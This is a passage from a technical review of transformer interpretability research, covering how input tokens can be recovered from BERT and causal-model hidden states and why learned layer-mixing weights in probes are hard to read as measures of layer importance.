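A trained function can recover much more of the input token from the deep layers. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) passed 408 examples, containing 21,723 tokens, through BERT-base. For each layer, they trained a function to turn a hidden state back into the input vector at the same position. They then found the input vector in the same example that was closest to the function's output, and counted how often it was the right one.

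Without any trained function, the hidden states stayed close to their own input vectors up to layer 4, after which the success rate for identifying tokens fell roughly linearly. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) also compared hidden states directly with input embeddings and found tokens less identifiable from layer 8 on. With a linear map and cosine similarity, however, Brunner and colleagues still identified 93% of the tokens at BERT's last layer. Euclidean distance worked less well, and they conjecture that BERT encodes most of a token's identity in the direction rather than the length of its hidden state.

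The lookup chose among an average of only 58 tokens, not the whole vocabulary, which makes the 93% less impressive. The target vectors also included the position embedding, so any remaining information about position could have helped the lookup. But Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, which suggests that position does not account for most of the success.

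They also tested each map on layers it had not been trained on. The map trained on layer 1 dropped below 70% at layers 11 and 12. The map trained on layer 12 scored 94% on its own layer and higher on nearly every earlier one. So the form in which a linear map can recover a token's identity at the top layer is already present in lower layers. This fits the view that the residual connection carries part of the identity through every layer while the layers add other information. It fits less well with the idea that BERT loses a token's identity and then encodes it again at the top.

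Brunner and colleagues also do not report a recovery in the last layers like the one in Voita's masked model. BERT has twice as many layers as that model and was also trained to predict whether one sentence follows another, which they think changed the last layer. The linear map may matter too, because if it can be used to identify the input token in the middle layers, where clustering fails, the top layers have little loss to recover from.

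A high identification rate doesn't mean that the state consists mostly of the original token. To measure the mixture, Brunner and colleagues calculated how sensitive the hidden state $e_j^l$, at position $j$ after layer $l$, is to a small change in each input vector $x_i$. They expressed this as a share of the total:

$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

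The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. It was usually still the largest share, but for 30% of tokens in the last two layers, some other token contributed more. A linear map could still identify many of these tokens. A small contribution is enough if it lies in a direction where the other contributions don't interfere.

In the same way, Brunner and colleagues tried to recover the tokens one, two and three places to the left or right. They succeeded much less often than with the token at the same position, and the success rate fell with both distance and depth. It also differed between left and right neighbours, although BERT's training lets it use both sides. The hidden state of "barks" in a deep layer thus still identifies "barks" far better than it identifies "dog".

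### Gradual loss and sudden erasure in causal models

Causal models have no comparable need to keep the current token readable in the top layers. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe had to identify the current token, one of the three before it, or the next one from the whole vocabulary, a much harder task than choosing among 58. On ordinary text, accuracy in Llama-2-7b declined smoothly with depth for the current and previous tokens and rose for the next token. The decline agrees with the steady fall Voita and colleagues found in their small causal model.

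That average combines tokens that behave very differently. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into four pieces: "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". At the last piece of such a word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes became much worse at identifying both the current and the preceding tokens within the early layers. The decline was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of a name. Feucht and colleagues propose that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word or name. If so, a token's identity can become hard to read in the early layers because they have converted it into a more useful representation, well before the model predicts the next token.

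Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, tested what information a model displaces when it predicts the next token. In an ordinary 12-layer causal transformer, a linear probe for the previous token had a loss of 2.16 at layer 10 and 3.98 at layer 12, where a higher loss means the probe recovers the token less well. Kim also trained models with two separate stacks of layers, one to store context and another to predict the next token. In one of these models, the probe's loss was only 2.03 at the last of the 12 context layers, while in the prediction stack it rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12. Old tokens therefore stay readable even in the last layers when those layers don't also have to form a prediction, at least in models of this size, which had no more than a few hundred million parameters.

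### Why different prompts give different states

For causal models, the injectivity proof by Nikolaou and colleagues shows mathematically that the information is still there. It begins with two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and the squared distance between their last hidden states $r$ as a function of the model's weights $\theta$:

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so $h$ is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. A single choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case, and one is easy to construct. If the prompts differ in their last token, the model can pass the last embedding through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the differing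 token to the end. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same state.

The probability that the weights lie in the exceptional set stays zero after any finite number of training steps. A step of gradient descent is itself a real-analytic map, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that it cannot map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. Because the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once.

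The proof does not cover models with rounded weights or non-smooth activation functions, and it applies only to decoder-only models, not BERT or Voita's masked model. Two tokens with identical embeddings are indistinguishable, and even different states can be extremely close together.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last states of 100,000 prompts to see how close any two come in practice. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last. They counted only distances below 0.000001 as collisions and found none, even in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits. Hidden states often grow longer with depth, which increases the distances between them, so the larger distances in later layers don't necessarily mean that prompts become easier to tell apart.

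### Finding the input by testing candidates

The left-to-right search of Nikolaou and colleagues works because a causal model's state depends only on the current token and those before it. Once "The dog" is known, "barks" is the only next word that reproduces the third state. Trying the vocabulary in random order is slow, so the algorithm uses gradients to try promising tokens first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with about 3,900 seconds for random order, and deeper layers took only slightly longer. The method needs the states at all positions. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

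In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) start with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown embedding at each position and adjust it by gradient descent until the model's last-layer state is close to the target. They then find the real tokens whose embeddings are nearest to this vector, run the model on them in order of distance, and accept the first that reproduces the target state.

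This method exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2 Small with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. On a common set of 100 prompts, the earlier algorithm was more accurate (100% against 96%) and almost 50 times faster. But the slower method can detect its own mistakes. A wrong token leaves a mismatch with the target state, and the mismatch grows at later positions because every later test includes that token.

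Most failures involved tokens that begin a word, and the most common were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that frequent tokens like these lie close together in GPT-2's embedding table, so a slight error leads to the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits were much easier to recover. Voita's estimate therefore calls for caution, because it used only the 1,000 most frequent tokens. If these also lie close together in other models, a method based on distance will confuse them sooner than it would confuse rarer words.

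Exact recovery can also depend on fine numerical detail. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a network that reconstructed 94% of whole prompts exactly from GPT-2's hidden states. The success rate fell to zero when Bell added random noise that was strongest in the coordinates that affect the model's predictions least.

### Lost to one tool and recoverable with another

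These results are compatible because "recoverable" means something different in each study. K-means can miss token identity when context dominates the differences between states, while a linear map learns from examples which directions to read. Candidate testing uses the model's own weights to compute the state each possible token would produce, then looks for a match, so it would work even if no simple probe could read the token from the state. The injectivity proof rules out real loss in causal models, apart from a few exceptions, so a "lost" token is nearly always still recoverable but hard to read.

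Simpler tools, such as linear probes, are more relevant to what deep layers do, because a layer can't search for the token by rerunning the layers below it on thousands of candidate words. If a linear probe can recover the token from a state, the next layer can probably use that information too. If only a search can recover it, a fresh copy of the embedding may help the layer even though the state still determines the token.

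### Rebuilding words from single characters

The clearest case of reconstruction comes from input in which the original token never appears. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions split into single characters, so that "France" arrived as six tokens. At every layer, they compared each hidden state with the input embeddings and listed the five best-matching tokens. A token from the normally tokenized question counted as recovered at a layer if it appeared in any of that layer's lists. They used four sets of questions, and the table gives the range across the sets.

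| Model | Tokens recovered at the best layer | Change in accuracy with character input | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7–96.8% | −3.5 to −7.8 points | most in early layers, then stays high |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1–55.4% | −2.3 to −9.1 points | gradual |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9–71.2% | −30.8 to −35.8 points | about a quarter of tokens early, then a sharp rise in middle to late layers |

This score could count a word that the model merely expects to come next. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the positions of a word's own characters. The scores were slightly lower, but the differences between models and the patterns across layers were the same. No character's embedding is the embedding of the whole word, so the layers must have computed the word's identity.

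The models recovered each word largely from its own letters. When Yang and colleagues stopped the characters of each word from attending to one another in the first five layers, recovery fell in all three models. Blocking this attention from an early layer onward also reduced accuracy. In one example, they asked for the capital of France and blocked the attention only within the word "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, and "Rome" was almost as likely. The model still processed the question as one about a capital, but no longer reliably identified the country.

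Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models use the recovered words. They removed the direction of each word's output embedding from the states of its characters, from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy dropped sharply when the removal began early but hardly at all when it began late. Starting earlier also removes the direction from more layers, which accounts for some of the difference. But in Llama, most of the words became recoverable only in the later layers, where removing their directions barely reduced accuracy. A token's identity can therefore become easy to recover again in later layers without mattering much to the answer.

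Recovery doesn't predict accuracy well across model families. Qwen recovered fewer words than Llama but lost far less accuracy. Qwen may depend less on whole words, or the test may miss some of them, since it compares hidden states directly with the embedding table. In BERT, a similar direct comparison missed many tokens that a trained linear map could identify. Qwen's low score comes mainly from longer tokens. It recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters.

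## Layer weights learned by a probe on a frozen model

A probe trained on a single layer cannot combine information from several layers. Researchers therefore also give a probe a weighted sum of all the layers and learn the weights during training. They often treat a large weight as a sign that the layer holds much of the information the task needs.

### The scalar mix

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced the method with ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. ELMo computes a vector for each word from its characters and passes it through two LSTM layers. (An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory along.) This gives three vectors per word. Earlier systems had used only the top one for tasks such as question answering. ELMo's users take a weighted sum of all three, now called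 the scalar mix:

$$m = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j h_j, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(w).$$

Here $h_j$ is the word's vector at layer $j$. The softmax weights $s_j$ set the proportions of the mix, and $\gamma$ sets its overall size. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and the raw numbers $w$ together with the task model, while the language model stays frozen. A 12-layer model needs only 14 extra numbers, and the same weights apply to every word of every sentence.

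When Peters and colleagues used only the top layer and left out the scale $\gamma$, the system scored well below its baseline on textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and failed to train at all on semantic roles. $\gamma$ multiplies every layer by the same factor, so it cannot correct for differences in vector length between layers. Normalising each layer before mixing sometimes helped. Without normalisation, a layer can receive a large weight just because its vectors are short, which is how Fayyaz and colleagues explain the large weight on XLNet's embedding layer.

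ELMo's training could also include a penalty, $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, on large raw numbers. Equal raw numbers give equal weights, so a strong penalty turns the mix into a plain average. Comparing a strong penalty with a weak one shows how much the learned weights contribute:

| Task | Without ELMo | Top layer only | Near-average ($\lambda = 1$) | Learned weights ($\lambda = 0.001$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
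| Question answering | 80.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Textual entailment | 88.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| Semantic roles | 81.6 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

Learning the weights added 0.2 points on each task. Quite different weights could therefore have performed almost as well, which is a reason not to conclude much from their exact values.

### Weight on the embedding

In *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), the same group applied the scalar mix to a transformer. The model had two stacks of six layers, one reading left to right and the other right to left. Its layer 0 built each word's vector from the word's letters instead of looking it up in a table, but the vector still didn't depend on the surrounding words, just like an ordinary embedding.

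For named entity recognition and for inference between sentences, the transformer's weights fell mainly on layer 0 and the first contextual layer. For constituency parsing, which divides a sentence into nested phrases, the largest weights were at or near the layers where separate linear probes did best. Semantic role labelling provides no evidence either way, because training on that task was unstable without a penalty on the weights, and the penalty left them almost equal.

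The parsing result supports treating a layer's weight as a sign of the information in that layer, because two different methods identified the same layers. The weight on layer 0 is harder to interpret. The task models were much larger than an ordinary probe and had LSTM layers, which could build context from plain word vectors. They may have needed the frozen model mainly for the identity and form of each word. But the parser also contained an LSTM and still put more weight on contextual layers, so the weights must also depend on the task.

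Peters and colleagues also tested what layer 0 contained. On analogies of form, such as "bird" to "birds" and "goat" to "goats", the transformer's layer 0 was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 77.9% for GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. On analogies of meaning, such as "Athens" to "Greece" and "Oslo" to "Norway", it scored 48.8% and GloVe scored 79.2%. They conclude that layer 0 reliably encodes only the forms of words. This conclusion fits the transformer less well than their four-layer LSTM, which scored 11.5% on analogies of meaning.

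### Eight tasks on BERT

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick studied the weights themselves. They froze BERT and trained a probe for each of eight tasks: part of speech, constituents (phrase types), dependencies, entities, semantic roles, coreference, relations between nouns, and semantic proto-roles (properties such as whether a participant acted on purpose). Each probe receives the mixed vectors of one or two spans of words and labels the spans. It has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any information about the context must come from BERT's hidden states.

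They summarised each set of weights by its centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by $s_\ell$:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell.$$

Their other measure, cumulative scoring, trains a new series of probes. The first uses only layer 0, the next mixes layers 0 and 1, and so on until a probe has every layer. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the difference between two neighbouring probes on evaluation data, $\Delta_\ell = \text{Score}_\ell - \text{Score}_{\ell-1}$. Averaging the layer numbers by these gains gives the expected layer:

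$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}.$$

Take an invented model with three layers above the embedding:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the full mix | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Score with all layers up to this one | 80 | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Gain | – | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The centre of gravity is $0 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.2 + 2 \times 0.4 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$. The expected layer is $(1 \times 8 + 2 \times 4 + 3 \times 1)/13$, or about 1.5.

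The expected layer leaves out whatever the probe can already do at layer 0. For part of speech, the probe gets 89% of the tags right from the embeddings alone, so an early expected layer describes how early in BERT the probe can tag the remaining words, such as "barks" used as a noun.

Tenney and colleagues found that both measures gave the same order in the 24-layer BERT-large, with part of speech earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The weights tended to concentrate on a few layers for syntactic tasks but were close to uniform for relations and proto-roles, where the score kept improving across nearly all layers. BERT-base, with half as many layers, showed much the same order at similar relative depths.

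The order holds on average but not for every sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the low-layer probes on BERT-base label "toronto" as a place. After the semantic-role probes identify it as the thing "smoked", the entity label changes to an organisation, the sports team. Entity labels usually come before semantic roles, but here the role is identified before the entity label is final.

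### Early gains and late weights

In BERT-large, the largest score gains for many tasks come in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to heuristic shortcuts. Shallow statistics are enough to guess many examples, but the difficult ones may not be resolved until much later layers. They also observe that the highest weights fall on or just after the last layers that improve the score, especially when the weights are highly concentrated.

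The gap makes sense because cumulative scoring adds layers from the bottom up, so it credits the lowest layer at which the probe can solve an example, even if every later layer would do just as well. The full mix includes all 25 sets of vectors from the start, without favoring the lowest. Since the residual connection carries earlier content forward, a deep hidden state can work for the easy examples as well as the hard ones.

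Suppose layer 5 is enough for 90% of the examples, and layer 15 is enough for the same 90% plus another 4%. Cumulative scoring gives layer 15 only 4 points. A probe with access to all the layers can still put most of its weight on layer 15, because that layer alone is enough for all 94%.

The embedding layer can thus get a small weight even when the task depends mostly on the word itself. The weights show where the probe reads the information, which may be many layers above the layer it came from.

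### How firm the order is

Niu and colleagues compared both summary measures with the order of the tasks in a traditional language-processing pipeline. The expected layer correlated strongly with that order ($r = 0.933$, $p = 0.0005$). The centre of gravity correlated only weakly ($r = 0.319$, $p = 0.44$), and with eight tasks a correlation that size could easily arise by chance. Near-uniform weights probably contribute to the weak correlation. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give a centre of 12, so a task whose information is spread across the layers has a centre near the middle, whatever its position in the pipeline.

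Niu and colleagues don't trust the expected layer either. The gains peak within the first four layers for every task, and in layer 1 for six of the eight. Tasks with a higher expected layer therefore differ mainly in how far their smaller gains extend up the network. They also object that layer numbers are only ranks, so averaging them is a statistical mistake. And the pipeline order correlates almost as well with how unevenly the gains are distributed over the layers ($r = -0.869$) as with the expected layer. The evidence fits a model that handles semantics later and one that handles every kind of information in parallel but spreads semantics more evenly over the layers equally well.

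Other methods do not always reproduce the order. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) calculated centres of gravity from subnetworks of a model instead of from mixing weights, and found that semantic roles, constituents and coreference had lower centres than part of speech. *Derivational Probing* (2025) notes that the expected layer was meant to show a broad progression of abilities, not to pinpoint the layers that build particular syntactic structures.

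### Dutch and multilingual BERT

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, tested whether the pattern extends beyond English. On Dutch text, they probed the 12-layer models BERTje, trained only on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The tasks were predicting part of speech, dependency labels, entities and coreference.

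The weights generally peaked in layers 5 to 9 and fell toward the top, with multilingual BERT always peaking earlier than BERTje. Like Fayyaz and colleagues, de Vries and colleagues think the weights fall because the model has to output tokens. They think the first and last layers hold the most information about token identity, so the peak in between suggests that the probes were using more than the word itself.

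Probes on BERTje put more weight on layer 0 than probes on multilingual BERT did, except on coreference, where the difference was small. De Vries and colleagues point out that the multilingual model shares its word pieces among languages, which makes each piece more ambiguous. A piece that occurs in Dutch, English and German is weaker evidence of a Dutch word's part of speech. The weight on layer 0 thus depends on the vocabulary as well as the task.

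They also warn that the weights are learned only from training data and may not show how important a layer is for unseen text, a limitation of all such studies. In their own cumulative scores, test accuracy sometimes fell when they added upper layers, even though the probe could have given those layers almost no weight. They interpret these falls as overfitting. Most of the falls occurred where the weights were also declining, so a better-trained probe might give the top layers even less weight.

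De Vries and colleagues used two datasets each for part of speech and dependencies, one from Wikipedia and one from news, and the layer weights were mostly the same across the two sources.

A single summary of part-of-speech tagging can hide differences between word classes. De Vries and colleagues trained a separate probe on each layer of both models, 26 in total. All the probes correctly tagged the same 85% of the test words, so they examined the remaining 1,720. Words from closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, generally stayed easy to tag after layer 6. Among the open classes, adjectives and adverbs became clearly harder to tag in later layers, while verbs did not.

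Some words became harder to tag and then easier again. BERTje's probes mistagged the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, but tagged it correctly in the layers before and after. A centre of gravity can hide this pattern. If layers 0 and 12 each had half the weight, the centre would be layer 6, which had no weight. De Vries and colleagues note that the centre matches the peak only if the weights roughly follow a bell curve. They recommend combining several layers rather than choosing the single best one when using the model's hidden states as input to another system.

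### A mix of all layers or one good layer

Researchers still use the scalar mix on newer models. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) applies it to LLaMA 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, alongside probes on single layers. In *HydraQE* (2026), a system that rates speech translations, the learned weight is concentrated on layers 16 to 24 of the underlying model, with almost none on the lowest and highest layers.

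*Shared Doubt* (2026) tested the stability of the layer weights in a probe that estimates a language model's confidence across languages, using models that included Llama 3.1 8B. Training the probe on a different language changed the weights less than retraining it with a different random seed, and the relative importance of the layers was broadly similar across languages. Removing layers with larger weights also tended to cause more damage. Yet a probe with fixed, equal weights performed about as well. The paper attributes this to the residual connection, which makes neighbouring layers similar. If two layers hold nearly the same vector, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the sum, so training does little to favour either.

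Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, set the scalar mix against a method that picks one layer without using any task labels. Their Stable Geometry Index scores each layer by the shape of the cloud of vectors that a sample of texts produces. One of its components is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the vectors spread:

$$e_\ell = \exp\left(-\sum_i \pi_{\ell,i} \log \pi_{\ell,i}\right).$$

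Here $\pi_{\ell,i}$ is the share of direction $i$ in the sum of the layer's singular values, which measure how far the cloud extends in each direction. If ten directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is 10. The index is also higher when the singular values depart from a simple power law and when the cloud is not too flat in any direction. A final term raises the index for layers about four fifths of the way up the model.

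The comparison with the scalar mix covered 191 combinations of encoder model, dataset and test setting. All used the vector of the special marker at the start of the input. Scores are rank correlations for sentence-similarity tasks and accuracies for all other tasks.

| Choice of layers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Best single layer, known only from the test results | 0.715 |
| Single layer chosen by the index | 0.697 |
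| Last layer | 0.692 |
| Learned mix of all layers | 0.683 |

The index beat the learned mix by 1.41 points. It scored higher on classification (0.740 against 0.720) and sentence similarity (0.657 against 0.620), and the two scored nearly the same on sentence-pair classification (0.655 against 0.656).

The mix did worse than the last layer, even though it can reproduce any single layer by giving that layer nearly all the weight. The problem must therefore lie in its training rather than in a lack of information. The mix may have overfitted, as de Vries and colleagues warned, or its weights may have stayed too close to equal during training.

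The index also depends indirectly on labels, although the method is called "label-free", because its preference for a certain depth comes from earlier probing studies that used them. In a larger evaluation of 383 combinations, the index improved on the last layer by 1.20 points, 40% of what a perfect choice would have gained. Without the depth term, the improvement was 0.73 points.

ELMo's learned mix, by contrast, beat its top layer on all three tasks in the comparison above. ELMo passed on a vector for every word, whereas Batra and colleagues used only the marker's vector for this test. At the marker, the low layers contain little information about the sentence, so including them can dilute the mix.

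Across their 25 models, the best layer was in the last third of the network in 66.8% of the runs that used the marker. When they averaged all the token vectors instead, it was in the first third in 61.1% of runs. They used averaging only for classification, so the tasks account for part of the difference. Averaging also gives the probe direct access to the words in the low layers.

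## Why a large layer weight need not mean an important layer

A layer's weight multiplies that layer's vector, so its effect depends on the vector and on the other terms in the sum. This applies both to a probe's mixing weights and to weights inside the model. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* treats a higher mixing weight as evidence that a layer contains more information about the task, but a layer with a large weight can still contribute little to the sum.

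### Short vectors need large weights

In the sum $s = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, layer $i$ contributes the vector $\alpha_i v_i$, whose length is the weight times the norm of $v_i$. As a share of all the lengths, this is

$$c_i = \frac{\alpha_i \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_j \alpha_j \lVert v_j \rVert}.$$

If two layers have norms 1 and 10 and each gets a weight of 0.5, their contributions have lengths 0.5 and 5, so the second layer supplies about 91% of the total. The two layers contribute equally only if their weights are about 0.91 and 0.09.

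Weights learned inside the model are even harder to interpret because the layers train along with them. If a layer's output doubles while its weight falls from 0.4 to 0.2, its contribution stays the same. ELC-BERT, Charpentier and Samuel's masked language model that learns such weights, also has a normalised variant.

### XLNet's embedding layer

Differences in length may explain an odd result for XLNet. Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, compared six ways of pooling a phrase's token vectors into one, using eight frozen models and six tasks. Each probe received a learned mix of all the layers. One task was coreference, such as linking "his" to "John" in "John is his own enemy".

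Coreference probes generally put most of their weight on the higher layers, which makes sense because "his" has the same embedding whoever it refers to. With XLNet-large, however, the embedding layer got the largest weight under two of the pooling methods, the two that worked best for that model.

Toshniwal and colleagues only called the large weight on XLNet's embedding layer odd. Fayyaz and colleagues read them as concluding that XLNet relies heavily on that layer, and they dispute that conclusion. They ran the same 500 tokens through BERT and XLNet and measured the norm at each layer. BERT's norms are about the same at every layer, but XLNet's embedding layer has a far smaller norm than its other layers. In their view, the large weight compensates for the short vectors and does not indicate how much information the layer holds.

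Their single-layer probes support this. On coreference, XLNet's embedding layer has a compression of 2.65, the lowest of all 13 layers, while layer 9 reaches 3.97. The comparison is imperfect because these scores come from XLNet-base and the unusual weights come from XLNet-large.

Fayyaz and colleagues also normalised the hidden states before mixing them, which they recommend especially for XLNet. They show the new weights in an appendix chart but don't discuss them, and they base their conclusions about the layers on the separate probes. So the main evidence against treating the original weight as a measure of how much the probe relies on a layer comes from the norms and the single-layer scores.

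Toshniwal and colleagues also tested replacing the learned weights with a plain average of the layers, in which short embedding vectors count for very little. For the two pooling methods with the odd weights, XLNet's coreference score fell from 90.9 to 90.7 for one and stayed at 90.8 for the other. Averaging also changes the other layers' weights, but the whole learned pattern, including the peak on the embedding, improved the score by at most 0.2 points.

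### Large weights on useless layers

Compensation for length can't explain every large weight, because amplifying a layer the probe can't use doesn't improve its predictions. Speech researchers use the same weighted sum to test models that turn audio into hidden states. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the last layers of the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM have very small values and receive extremely large weights. Yet the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 contains no useful information.

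A probe may give a large weight to an unimportant layer because softmax weights have to add up to 1. If a layer's vector is near zero, the probe can put weight there that would do harm on other layers. Suppose the useful layer has a norm of 10 and the probe performs best with an input of length 1. It can get that input by giving the useful layer a weight of 0.1 and putting the other 0.9 on a layer with a norm of 0.01. The layer with 90% of the weight then supplies less than 1% of the sum.

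Researchers can avoid this by normalising each layer before mixing or by correcting the weights afterwards. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (2024) corrects the weights, for a model whose blocks produce vectors of different dimensions. A learned matrix $A_l$ maps each block's output to a common dimension, so the paper multiplies each weight by the matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with matrix norms of 1 and 8 become 0.8 and 1.6, which reverses their order. This corrects for the matrix but not for the length of its input vectors.

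Even vectors of equal length can differ in how much of that length is useful. Suppose layer A represents singular verbs as (10, 1) and plural verbs as (10, −1), while layer B uses (1, 1) and (1, −1). After normalisation, the second coordinate, the only one that distinguishes singular from plural, has a size of about 0.1 in layer A and 0.7 in layer B. Layer A therefore needs about seven times the weight to produce the same difference. Batra and colleagues similarly note that a linear probe needs a larger coefficient to use a direction in which the vectors vary little, and that this can amplify noise.

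### Layers that are nearly alike

Very different weights can also produce the same weighted sum. Suppose three successive layers hold the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Weights of (0, 1, 0) give (1, 1), and so do weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5). The middle layer has all the weight in the first case and none in the second, but the probe receives the same input in both.

Real layers are seldom so exactly aligned, but neighbouring ones are similar enough to cause the same problem. Moving weight $\delta$ from layer $i$ to layer $j$ changes the sum by $\delta(v_j - v_i)$. If both vectors have norm 10 and their difference has norm 1, moving half of the total weight changes the sum by only 0.5, about 5% of its length.

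Weights that are free to change like this should vary between training runs, as they did in *Shared Doubt*. But Toshniwal and colleagues report that the weights for a given model and task were fairly consistent across their six pooling methods.

The weights that de Vries and colleagues found hardly differed between datasets. They also formed smooth curves when placed in layer order, although the probe has no information about that order. De Vries and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe responds to gradual changes in the hidden states. Training could produce smooth curves for a simpler reason, though. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixed vector $s$, then the gradient for the raw number $w_i$ behind each softmax weight is

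$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \alpha_i \, (v_i - s) \cdot g.$$

Two layers with almost the same vectors and the same starting weight get almost the same gradient, so their weights rise and fall together. Runs that all start from equal weights may therefore agree even when many other weightings would work just as well. Starting each run from different weights would be a stronger test.

The same frozen layers can also get very different weights depending on the design of the probe, so the weights are not a property of the layers alone. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023) trained different classifiers on the same frozen speech models. For emotion recognition, a simple linear classifier drew on a single high layer, the last one in HuBERT and WavLM. Larger classifiers made better use of features from several levels.

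### The embedding inside later layers

The hidden states in a pre-LN transformer already contain the embedding because of the residual connection. If $X_0$ is the embedding and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the outputs of the first two layers, then $X_1 = X_0 + f_1$ and $X_2 = X_1 + f_2 = X_0 + f_1 + f_2$.

Suppose a later layer receives $X_0$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ with weights of −0.2, 0 and 1. The negative weight seems to mean that the layer works against the embedding. But the sum is

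$$-0.2X_0 + X_2 = 0.8X_0 + f_1 + f_2,$$

so most of the embedding is still there. The direct weight only adjusts what arrives through $X_2$.

For any weights $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the same substitution gives

$$\alpha_0X_0 + \alpha_1X_1 + \alpha_2X_2 = (\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 + \alpha_2)X_0 + (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)f_1 + \alpha_2f_2.$$

Softmax weights sum to 1, so the embedding $X_0$ always has a total coefficient of 1, however the probe divides the weight among layers. Weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) give $X_0 + 0.3f_1 + 0.1f_2$, while (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) give $X_0 + 0.9f_1 + 0.7f_2$. Putting more weight on the embedding layer therefore reduces the coefficients of the later layers' updates and leaves the embedding's coefficient unchanged. The embedding's share of the sum still grows, and the scale factor $\gamma$ in the scalar mix can then enlarge the whole sum.

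Normalising the hidden states first changes these totals. If $X_0$ has a norm of 1, $X_2$ has a norm of 10 and each gets a weight of 0.5, the embedding's coefficient is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The coefficients also don't account for copying or cancelling inside the layers. If $f_1$ contains $-0.5X_0$, the 0.8 in the earlier example drops to 0.3. A sum over the embedding and the separate layer outputs $f_i$ avoids the explicit overlap, but a layer can still copy the embedding into its output.

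### What softmax weights cannot do

Because softmax weights cannot be negative, the total coefficient of $f_2$ can never exceed that of $f_1$, and neither can exceed the embedding's. Isolating what layer 2 added would require computing $X_2 - X_1$, with weights of 1 and −1. The closest a probe can get with these two hidden states is to put nearly all its weight on $X_2$, which also includes the embedding and $f_1$ in full. This large weight can make everything in layer 2 seem important, even when only a small part of it is useful to the probe.

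Softmax weights sum to 1, so a layer's weight can also fall when nothing about that layer has changed. If training raises one of three equal raw numbers by 2, that layer's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.79 and the other two drop to 0.11 each. Whether a weight is large also depends on the number of layers. A weight of 0.06 is above average for the 25 sets of vectors in BERT-large but below average for the 13 in BERT-base.

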